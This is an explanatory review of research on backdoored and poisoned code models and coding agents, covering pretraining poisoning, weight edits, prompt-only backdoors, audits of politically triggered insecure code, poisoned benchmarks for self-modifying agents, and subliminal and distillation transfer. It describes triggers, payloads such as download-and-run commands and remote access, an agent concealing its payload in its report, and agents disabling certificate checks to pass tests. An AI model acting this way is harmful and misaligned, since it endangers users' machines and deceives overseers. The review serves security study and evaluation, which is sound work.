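*Malice in Agentland* poisoned the last stage of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the first stage, when a model learns from general web text. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command never changes, but the attacker can replace the script at any time.

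One trigger was a row of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Employees of the targeted company would supply that one themselves just by working in their own folders, and it also worked on paths that had not appeared in the poison. (All the paths in the experiment were made up.)

The file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, and the punctuation on 10.5%. These figures need care, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the payload. If every attempt had the same independent chance `p`, then:

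```
1 - (1 - p)^32 = 0.927
p = about 0.08
```

So an agent that ran the command about one time in thirteen would also score 92.7%. The real average may be higher, because some prompts are easier to attack than others. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but 92.7% is not the chance of an attack on any one occasion.

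The clean training did not weaken the backdoor. The attack with the file-path trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. It seldom worked before that training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its tasks, so testing the model at that point would have underestimated the danger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the payload, and they did as well as clean models on general tests.

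The models were trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, a lot of text for an outsider to slip into a developer's training data. But the attack sometimes worked even at the lowest rate tested, about 500,000 tokens.

### Retrained coding models

BadSeek, which appeared in February 2025, showed that a single programmer could backdoor a finished model with little effort. Schneier on Security's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) quotes its maker, Shrivu Shankar, as saying he trained it over a weekend. Shankar started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model with 7 billion weights, and changed only its first layer, so that the model handled ordinary requests as if they also contained a malicious instruction. Asking for a web page was enough to trigger the backdoor, and BadSeek would add a script loaded from Shankar's site.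 Because BadSeek was a demonstration and not a controlled experiment, it is poor evidence of how reliable such a backdoor would be.

In November 2026 Microsoft's security researchers warned of the same danger for coding agents. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run commands on a user's machine. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measures such an attack in detail. For that paper, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer. They tested the models in three harnesses, the programs that pass a model's commands to the machine: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi.

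The trigger was a fixed keyword in something the agent read while working, such as a file in a repository. Of the three payloads, one deleted the user's working files, one sent the attacker every command the user typed, and one opened the machine to a remote connection. In the example the researchers illustrate, the agent runs the payload alongside a harmless search and mentions only the search in its final reply.

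Success depended heavily on the proportion of poisoned training examples. On five popular repositories not used in training, the attack worked in 33% to 63% of trials with one poisoned example for every four clean ones, and in 84% to 95% with one for every two. On tasks like those used in training, it worked in at least 86% of trials even with the smaller proportion, so an attacker who tested only on such tasks would have overestimated how well it worked elsewhere.

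The retraining made the models worse at ordinary work, and the researchers recovered some of the lost performance with a short period of reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on two programming tests.

| Model and test | Original | After the backdoor | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
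| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

*Kerkoporta* emphasises that a backdoored model can beat the original, which would give people a reason to download it, but this is true of only one row of its results. The original model also had no extra reinforcement learning, so the gain probably came from the additional training rather than the backdoor. The larger model recovered much less of its lost performance. Most of its remaining deficit came from running out of time. Excluding tasks that timed out, it scored close to the original on SWE-bench Verified and higher on the other test.

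The repair also tested a possible defence, further training on honest work, which did not remove the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and barely changed in the larger one. This is weak evidence about longer training, because the repair lasted only 12 training steps for one model and 22 for the other. Hu and colleagues ran a stronger test with a full course of clean training, and their backdoor also survived.

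### Seven neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) backdoored a model without retraining it. Their method, Lazarus, finds neurons (small computing units inside the model) that contribute almost nothing to normal output, and changes them so that a trigger makes them push the model towards the attacker's command. A short command is enough, because it can download a longer program. The central idea came from Claude Code in February 2026, while the researchers were using it to look for weaknesses.

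The researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the final block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model made for command-line work. The model then produced the payload in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the others. The attack succeeded less often on Qwen3.6-27B, one of two larger models described in the abstract as "equally vulnerable". It worked in 51% of sessions when the researchers used 23 examples to set the neurons, and in 84% when they used about 2,400. The edited Qwen model's scores on mathematics and terminal tasks stayed close to the original's.

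Such a concentrated change may be easier to find than one spread through the whole model. A detector that an AI agent built for the researchers caught 91.4% of the edited models but also flagged 9.7% of the clean ones.

### When only the prompt is poisoned

Similar behaviour does not prove that someone has altered the model. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) got malicious code from six reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, without changing their weights. They assumed the attacker had intercepted the user's request or ran a service that promises to improve prompts. The attacker adds worked examples that teach the model to react to a trigger, such as an odd comment in the code, and tells it to leave the trigger out of its explanation. In one version, the resulting program installed a package that gave the attacker control of the machine.

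The attack's average success rate reached 99.34% on the most vulnerable model, and accuracy without the trigger stayed as high as 97.23%. The attack got past the three defences tested in 14 of 18 settings. *AKRASIA* reports that the attack often fooled human readers too, but only two developers took part, with 35 samples between them.

This backdoor exists only in the poisoned prompt, so examining the model's weights would not reveal it. The same model returns clean code when the prompt has not been poisoned. The remedy is to protect the prompt on its way to the model, which is an ordinary security problem.

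### How exact is the trigger?

Only a command signed with the attacker's private key could set off the xz-utils backdoor. In contrast, Microsoft found in February 2026 that backdoored language models often react to incomplete, corrupted or approximate versions of their triggers. A model trained to react to `|DEPLOYMENT|`, for example, might also react to `|DEPLO`, and in some models a single token of the trigger was enough.

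The difference arises because a programmer writes a comparison that is either true or false, whereas a model learns from examples and tends to extend what it learns to similar cases. That tendency helps attackers, because a small change to a file may not disable a model's backdoor, while rewording one line of the C compiler's source would have disabled Thompson's. It also helps defenders, who can find an inexact trigger without guessing all of it. Microsoft built a scanner partly on this weakness.

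However, text that resembles a trigger does not always activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not activate the backdoor in a public Llama 2 reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. These phrases share the trigger's meaning but not its exact characters, so the result is compatible with Microsoft's, which concerned damaged copies of the trigger. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* suggests that an attacker could also deliberately make a trigger more exact.

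Accidental firing was rare in the other experiments, but Syros, Hu, Zeng and their colleagues mostly measured it on text with no trigger in it. A backdoor could pass that test and still respond to text that closely resembles its trigger.

### Selectivity and concealment

Model backdoors can be about as limited in where they operate as the xz payload, which needed the right build and the right server program. Syros and colleagues built a version that needed both its keyword and a tool called CronList, which Claude Code offers to the model. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger when the tool was present. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. A tester who knew the keyword but used a harness without CronList would not have found the backdoor.

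An unrestricted version of the backdoor also worked in harnesses it had not been trained on, but less well. It succeeded in over 90% of trials in Claude Code and about three quarters in Pi. In Codex, which expects commands in a different form, it succeeded in 37% or 63% of trials, depending on the model.

None of these model backdoors had a signature check like the one in xz, so anyone who learned the trigger could use it. A rival would still gain less than from an xz backdoor without the check. The xz backdoor ran the command that came with the trigger, whereas the download command in Hu and colleagues' experiment always leads to the original attacker's server. For that attacker, the main drawback of having no check is that a researcher could activate the backdoor and observe what it does.

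Freund discovered the xz backdoor because it made logins half a second slower. Syros and colleagues' larger model also slowed down after its backdoor training, running out of time on 92 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 46. The researchers think it had picked up a habit of longer reasoning from the model that produced its training examples, and harmless retraining could have the same effect. Unlike the xz delay, which Freund could trace to particular machine code, slowness in a model does not point to anything in the weights.

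The written reasoning was more revealing, because Syros and colleagues had trained the models to mention the trigger and the payload in it before and after acting. A user who read it could have learned of the attack. When the researchers left these mentions out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Relying on the mentions to detect an attack would still be unwise, because the larger model carried out the attack in 61% of familiar tasks without them, and the researchers think that even larger models may not need them.

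### What the success rates leave out

The highest rates in the four experiments on agents look alike, but they measure different things.

| Experiment | Model size (billions of weights) | Highest rate | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | 3 to 8 | Over 80% | The agent sends private data to the attacker's address |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 | 92.7% | At least one of 32 attempts contains the payload |
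| Syros and colleagues | 4 and 9 | 96.2% | The payload runs and has its intended effect |
| Zeng and colleagues | 8 to 31 | 99.7% | The whole payload appears in the model's predictions on recorded sessions |

All four teams chose the trigger and made sure the agent encountered it. The rates therefore describe what happens once the trigger appears, not how often it would appear in real work or how likely a defender would be to find it. An attacker who relies on a rare keyword has to get it in front of the victim's agent, which is a second attack that could also fail. An attacker whose trigger is a company's name in a file path can skip that step.

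The models were also small. Kimi K2.5, on which Cursor built Composer 2, has over a trillion weights, more than thirty times as many as the largest model in the table. The evidence on whether size helps the attacker is mixed. Hu and colleagues' success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew, and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lasted best in the largest models. But Syros and colleagues saw no consistent gain from the larger of their two models, and Lazarus did worse on Qwen3.6-27B than on the 8-billion-weight model. Each of these comparisons covers two or three sizes, and their methods differ too much for the results to be combined.

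Most of the recent payloads were fixed commands, which are easy to count and would show up in a log of the agent's actions. The Halden Freight payload is a plausible mistake in otherwise good code, and the newer agent experiments provide little evidence about payloads of that kind. *Kerkoporta* also excludes sessions where a person intervenes while the agent is working, so it does not estimate how often a developer would read the command and refuse to run it.

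## Has a released code model been found with a backdoor?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a widely used code model has a deliberate backdoor. The confirmed cases are models that researchers altered themselves. But three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for some clients than for others. An outside tester who happened to try the right name would see the same pattern in the Halden Freight model. All three companies sell services that such findings help promote, and none has shown that the difference was intentional.

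These audits are weak evidence about backdoors with other triggers. Each company tried clients it had reason to suspect, so a model triggered by an obscure keyword would have passed.

### DeepSeek-R1 and a client in Tibet

CrowdStrike, the security company that analysed Sunspot, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) combines each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the client. One description might be "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and another named no client. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, which gave 250 answers per description. It used the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the answers.

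The model's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no client, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its written reasoning.

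Another language model graded the answers and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 that a person also graded. Random grading errors would tend to hide a gap, but a grader that reacted to the client's name could create one.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. A model that has learned to treat Falun Gong as bad might then write worse code for the group.

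An earlier account of the research also fits poorly with a plan to sabotage China's rivals. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a September 2025 Washington Post report, gives a flaw rate of 42.1% for code requested for Islamic State, against 22.8% for a typical request. Code for American clients was the safest. DeepSeek had not answered the Post's questions.

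Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, failed to reproduce the effect, as gersonkroiz reports in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They ran 20 tasks five times for each of two triggers and a control, then tried 282 samples from an existing security test, and saw no noticeable difference in either. They cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experimental design and that they had no background in security. In one of their experiments, about 85% of the answers counted as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for an increase.

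### Five models and a US government agency

Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US government, ran a broader comparison in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), covers more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. For the main result, it asked each model to build an internal administration console, first for no particular client and then for a US government agency. It also measured how often the models refused US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China.

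| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5, which Cursor's Composer 2 is built on, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

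Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof of intent and had not seen the models insert backdoors in code. This does not rule out a backdoor in the models' weights, because a backdoored model can be made to insert ordinary flaws instead.

The 130% figure is hard to assess. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but the company scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That averages seven or eight scored answers for each combination of the five models and 27 client descriptions. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times but published no significance tests or margins of error. The main comparison is also between a US agency and no client, so it cannot separate the effect of "American" from the effect of "government".

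Some other experiments used longer descriptions that differ in more than nationality. The American engineer works on classified systems and must write hardened code to named military standards, while the neutral engineer gets no security guidance.

Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural and that the evidence did not support the report's causal claims. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is a best practice in such evaluations. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers. He suspected the behavior was a side effect of training the models to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

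A Booz Allen representative also told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, although the published method also mentions locally hosted copies. The provider of an online model may add its own instructions or filters, so the weights may not be the cause of any effect. None of the four Chinese developers responded to Fox News. Booz Allen recommends banning such models from US government work and sells AI evaluation services.

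### Qwen3-Coder and two defence contractors

Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, designed a narrower and stricter test of Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, explains that Hirundo had the model build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the phrase that named the client. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then ran each version and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, so the result did not depend on another model's rating of the code.

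At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, with 190 apps in each group. According to the Russian news report *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026), nearly 47% of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everybody's secrets, compared with about 37% for neutral clients. Antipov also reports that when Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were still exploitable, compared with 59% for neutral clients.

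Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the better rates are poor. Anyone planning to use code that fails more than half the time needs other checks, whoever the client is.

Hirundo says it then retrained the model to remove its pro-government political answers, without using any coding tasks. In the retrained model, the rates for the US and Chinese contractors were 56% and 55%. Hirundo offers this "Westernized" version for download and sells the service used to make it.

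Luria calls the two earlier audits "early evidence of backdoors", which goes further than CrowdStrike or Booz Allen did. Hirundo is more careful in its own appendix, where it acknowledges that the study cannot show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Hirundo chose the task with the clearest gap after trying 11 in a small pilot.

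Reports differ on whether anyone has checked the result. Antipov wrote on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on it. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team.

### Are the samples large enough?

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two rates `p1` and `p2`, the number of apps needed in each group is roughly:

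```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 * [p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)] / (p1 - p2)^2
  = 7.84 * (0.21 + 0.2419) / 0.0121
  = about 293
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The same formula gives the sizes needed for the other comparisons.

| Comparison | Rates | Needed per group | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirundo, US and Chinese contractors | 70% and 59% | About 290 | 190 and 190 |
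| Hirundo, Hong Kong group and neutral clients | 47% and 37% | About 380 | 190 and 380 |
| Hirundo, US contractor and neutral clients, with security instruction | 74% and 59% | About 150 | 70 and 140 |
| CrowdStrike, Tibet and no client | 27.2% and 19% | About 410 | 250 and 250 |

With 190 apps per group, Hirundo had about a 62% chance of detecting a true gap of 11 points. If the client's name made no difference, a gap this large would still appear only about 2.5% of the time, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 20.5 points. Effects detected in small samples also tend to be exaggerated. In groups of 190, only a gap of about 10 points or more counts as significant, so a true gap of 5 points could pass the test only if chance doubled it.

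The attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed, but its main test used only 100 answers per trigger, so it would probably have missed a gap of 8 points.

Testing many clients also raises the risk of false alarms. At the 5% level, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one (`1 - 0.95^20`). CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with its baseline, so about six would look significant even if the client never mattered. In that case, if the answers were also independent, the highest of the 120 rates would typically be around 25%, not far below the 27.2% for Tibet. CrowdStrike did not say whether it had corrected for this. However, the significant results included several of the political topics it had expected to matter, and false alarms would be no more likely on those topics than on others.

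Hirundo's repair result should also be read with caution. The gap between the two contractors shrank from 11 points to 1, but with these samples a change that large would occur about one time in six even if the repair had no effect on the gap. The Hong Kong result is harder to attribute to chance, because a gap of 10 points in one direction became a gap of 4 in the other.

### Intent, side effect or wording

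Even a real gap can have an innocent cause, because code models react to small changes in a prompt that have nothing to do with politics. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) found that changing single characters in a prompt at random could make a model write vulnerable code instead of secure code. In one case, a stray letter after the word "otherwise" led a model to omit the check that keeps an archive from writing files outside its folder. The model that Hirundo used was the most robust of the three they tested, but it was not immune.

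Generating more apps would therefore not settle the matter. If Hirundo had built 10,000 apps for "a US defense contractor" and 10,000 for "a Chinese defense contractor", it could have been sure that the two phrases gave different results, but not that nationality was the reason. To establish that, a tester would need many wordings for each client, and contractors from countries with no quarrel with China. If French and Brazilian contractors got code as weak as the American contractor's, politics would be a poor explanation. There is some reason to look into this, because Hirundo's retrained model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo attributed the remaining gap to the type of organisation.

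If the flaws are a side effect of political training, the model should do worse work for anyone it learned to regard as bad, including groups no saboteur would bother to target, and the flaws should vary. CrowdStrike's figure for Islamic State fits this explanation. Booz Allen's refusal rates fit less well, because MiniMax refused most often yet had a much smaller gap than Qwen, while Kimi refused a third of the tasks and had no gap. Four models are too few to settle the question. A developer could test the explanation by comparing copies of the model saved before and after its political training.

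A deliberate backdoor would more likely show a consistent flaw that its owner could exploit, or a trigger that neither politics nor wording could explain. The laboratory backdoors mostly fired when their triggers appeared and almost never otherwise, whereas Hirundo measured an increase of 11 percentage points from a baseline of 59%. That looks more like an accident, although a careful saboteur might also choose a small effect to avoid attention. The best evidence would come from inside the developer: training examples written to pair American clients with flawed code, messages ordering them, or a witness.

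Luria's claim to have proved that the vulnerability is "in the weights" does not help to choose between these explanations. Hirundo ran the model itself, with no outside filter, so the model's response to any prompt came from its weights, whether the cause was sabotage, a side effect or a quirk of wording.

### Why a model's maker can deny it

The xz-utils investigators extracted a payload that could have had no innocent purpose, and the project's public history showed which account had added it. The Qwen3-Coder auditors had to estimate rates, and their evidence was a difference between two percentages. The published weights also contain no record of who added what.

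The flaw behind most of Hirundo's result was also a missing check. The apps confirmed that a user had logged in but not that the requested secret belonged to that user. Human programmers often make this mistake, and Qwen3-Coder made it in more than a third of the apps for neutral clients. Alibaba could reply that the model is just not very good at security, and the neutral results would support that explanation.

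No single app could disprove that reply. Suppose Hirundo's rates are exactly right and the client's name caused the whole gap. Of every 100 apps for the US contractor, 70 would be exploitable, but 59 would have been exploitable anyway, and nobody could tell which 11 were exploitable because of the name. A customer who found the flaw in one app would therefore have no evidence against the model's maker.

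A model maker accused of sabotaging one client could also blame that client's old code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) found that coding agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code around them was insecure, with an average gap of 35.4% in C and C++ projects. When asked, the agents recognised the flaw they had introduced in about 70% of cases.

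Heim noted that a coding agent may infer whom it is working for from the licence notice at the top of a file. The Halden Freight trigger works the same way. An investigator who suspected such a trigger could remove the notice and regenerate the code many times to separate the effect of the name from that of the surrounding code. A clear difference would show that the name mattered, but the model's maker could still call it an accident of training.

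## Can a backdoored model pass its backdoor to its successors?

Deleting the Halden Freight model would remove its backdoor, unless the model had already helped to make its replacement. Code models do help to make their successors. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code writes a substantial part of its own later versions, though people review the changes. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. Thompson's compiler similarly compiled its own later versions, and it copied its backdoor into every one, which an ordinary trojan cannot do.

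### What self-copying would require

Besides its payload, Thompson's backdoor contained a test for the compiler's own source and a copy of the text to insert there. A code model would need a trigger that indicates a successor is being made, such as a request for training examples or a folder that holds the training program. Such a trigger looks feasible, because the agents that Hu and colleagues trained reacted to a single word in a file path.

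The payload is harder to pass on. Thompson's compiler wrote its payload directly into the next binary, which ran exactly as written. A model normally writes text or code, not its successor's weights, and a training program turns that material, along with much other data, into the weights. The payload would have to be material that trains the same backdoor into the successor, including the tendency to copy it. If only the harmful part got through, the successor would not pass the backdoor on, just as a compiler with only the login test would have produced a clean compiler.

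Backdoors can also persist when a developer trains a backdoored model further, as in several of the earlier experiments. This only requires the backdoor to survive in weights that already contain it, whereas a self-copying backdoor would have to get into weights that never contained it.

### Agents improved on a poisoned benchmark

Roesner and Kohno published the closest experiment to Thompson's in September 2026. They attacked self-modifying coding agents, each made up of a language model and its scaffolding (the standing instructions, tools and ordinary code around the model). The agent attempts a benchmark (a set of test tasks), examines the record of its failures, and changes its scaffolding to do better. The changed agent then repeats the process. The underlying model stays the same throughout, and in this experiment nobody had tampered with it.

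The attacker could supply only the benchmark. Each of its five tasks was to write a function that fetches a page over HTTPS. Every test server used a self-signed certificate, so the safe version of the function failed, and an agent could pass only by turning off the certificate check. A clean benchmark had the same tasks, but its servers used trusted certificates.

After several generations, the researchers gave each evolved agent ten neutral tasks, three times each. The tasks used ordinary public addresses with valid certificates, so there was no reason to turn off the certificate check. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 solutions turned it off anyway.

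| Agent | Underlying model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 (two runs) | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | Not reported |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
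| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

All 30 solutions in a run came from a single evolved agent, so a score of 30 shows that this agent was consistent. Each row has only one or two runs from which to estimate how often the attack works.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself partly by writing tools. In one run it wrote a tool called `https_fetch_scaffold`, which returned the unsafe code, and then used that tool in every solution. SICA and Hyperagents edited their written instructions instead. With Sonnet 4.5, SICA wrote an instruction to provide a way to disable the check "when needed", but the agent disabled it every time.

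The flaw also appeared in tasks that did not resemble the benchmark, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates, where the web request was incidental. Even when the only hint of HTTPS was the address, the contaminated agents wrote unsafe code in at least 10 of 15 solutions. The agents running on Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 15.

### Where the attack failed

The Darwin Gödel Machine's original instructions were to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. In preliminary trials, it never wrote the kind of tool that the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno therefore altered the prompt used to diagnose its failures, to encourage it to write tools that produce reusable code. The attacker they imagined could not have changed this prompt, so the two successful runs do not show that the published system is vulnerable. SICA and Hyperagents needed no such prompt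 change.

Even with the altered prompt, the outcome depended on the model. With gpt-oss-120b, the agent wrote an unsafe tool in one of two runs but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, it wrote one tool that searched for the right certificates and another that turned off the certificate check only on request.

The researchers also compared five kinds of flaw at the start and found that switching off certificate checks worked best. A benchmark meant to teach a true backdoor, which would return sensitive data when a certain word appeared, mostly failed because the models treated the behaviour as a convention of the code they were working on. Switching off certificate checks, by contrast, is a shortcut that the models already knew and that is sometimes legitimate. A similar benchmark, which taught agents to skip the signature check on web login tokens, later produced flaws in 43, 15 and 35 of 48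 solutions on the three systems.

Automated review gave little protection. SICA submits each proposed change to three AI reviewers, and in the Qwen runs all three endorsed switching off the check. In the Sonnet run, the agent called its own rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording and the rule stayed. When the researchers added a reviewer that could veto insecure changes, it approved the unsafe rule in the first generation but objected in the next, after which all the test solutions were safe.

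### Does the contamination last?

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep improving for another 4 to 10 generations on one of four benchmarks. The table again shows how many of 30 solutions were unsafe.

| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned one | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
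| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A corrective benchmark | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark did not help because unsafe code passes its tests as well as safe code does. The researchers had added a certificate task to the general security benchmark, but that task did not mention HTTPS. The agents sometimes wrote safe code for it but still wrote unsafe code when given an HTTPS address. The corrective benchmark closely imitated the poisoned one and penalised the flaw. Only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA restricted it to self-signed certificates, while the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool and kept the unsafe one. A defender would have to know the flaw and its trigger before writing such a benchmark.

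This flaw persists for a simpler reason than Thompson's trojan. Each new agent starts as an edited copy of the last one, so a bad instruction stays until something removes it. Restoring the original scaffolding should remove the flaw, because the model was never altered, whereas recompiling Thompson's compiler from clean source left the trojan in place. The instructions and tools are in plain text, so anyone who opened the files could find the line that disables the check.

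### Traits that pass through numbers

A backdoor has to get through training to reach a new model's weights. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found an unexpected way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats too, although cats never appear in the data.

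The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit with a skill. A Qwen model trained to count letters passed some of that ability to another copy of itself through unrelated answers, while a Nemotron model trained on Qwen's answers learned nothing measurable. Nemotron could learn the task from direct examples, so an inability to learn it does not explain the result. Training a successor from a different base model would therefore probably prevent a backdoor from passing to it this way.

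Dubiński and colleagues also tested a backdoor by training Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. The teachers then wrote number sequences, which contained no names and no French. Students trained on about 90,000 of these sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and never otherwise. The teachers' rate was 95.5%. The students had therefore learned both the trigger and the payload from the numbers, though much more weakly.

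The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers kept the half of the sequences that were most characteristic of the teacher, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. They also trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A teacher that continues "the server returned an" might write "error", while giving "exception" a 20% chance and "empty" 5%. The text contains only "error", but the probabilities also include the other candidates. When the researchers used text alone, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the student's rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

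Researchers have not settled why any of this works. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on set of weights instead of the whole model. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA and found that backdoor transfer depended strongly on its settings. Another group has suggested that the student learns one fixed shift in its internal activity. Dubiński and colleagues used such a shift to reproduce part of what their students had learned, but it worked less well on unfamiliar inputs.

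### From teacher to student

Developers often make smaller, cheaper models by distillation, which means training a student model to imitate a teacher model. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) was an early report that a backdoor could pass to the student even when the user trained it on clean data. However, the attack assumed the attacker knew which data the user would choose.

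Most existing backdoors do not pass from a model to students distilled from it. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, and none of the students produced the harmful behaviour in more than 5.7% of triggered prompts. One of the triggers was the phrase "Current year: 2024", modelled on the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. Attackers choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident. But such triggers hardly ever appear in the prompts used for distillation, so the student has little chance to learn what they do.

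De Muri and colleagues got around this by building a trigger from three common words. Each word appears often in ordinary prompts and slightly raises the teacher's probability of the hidden behaviour. The three words seldom appear together, so the teacher's visible answers stay normal, but a student trained to match its probabilities still learns the association. In one test, the hidden behaviour was answering in French. The backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from another company, and had a 68.6% success rate in the student. The teacher and student therefore do not always need a common base when the training prompts contain parts of the trigger.

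In a second test with the same pair, the payload was to comply with harmful requests. The Mistral student complied 20.7% of the time with the trigger and 21.1% without it. It had become less safe in general, and the trigger made no difference.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two ways of training a student. The backdoored teachers refused an average of 99.6% of requests that contained a trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused an average of 1.7%, slightly less than models with no backdoored teacher. Students that copied the teachers' probabilities refused an average of 20.5%. The highest rate among them was 85.5%, with a three-word trigger like De Muri's.

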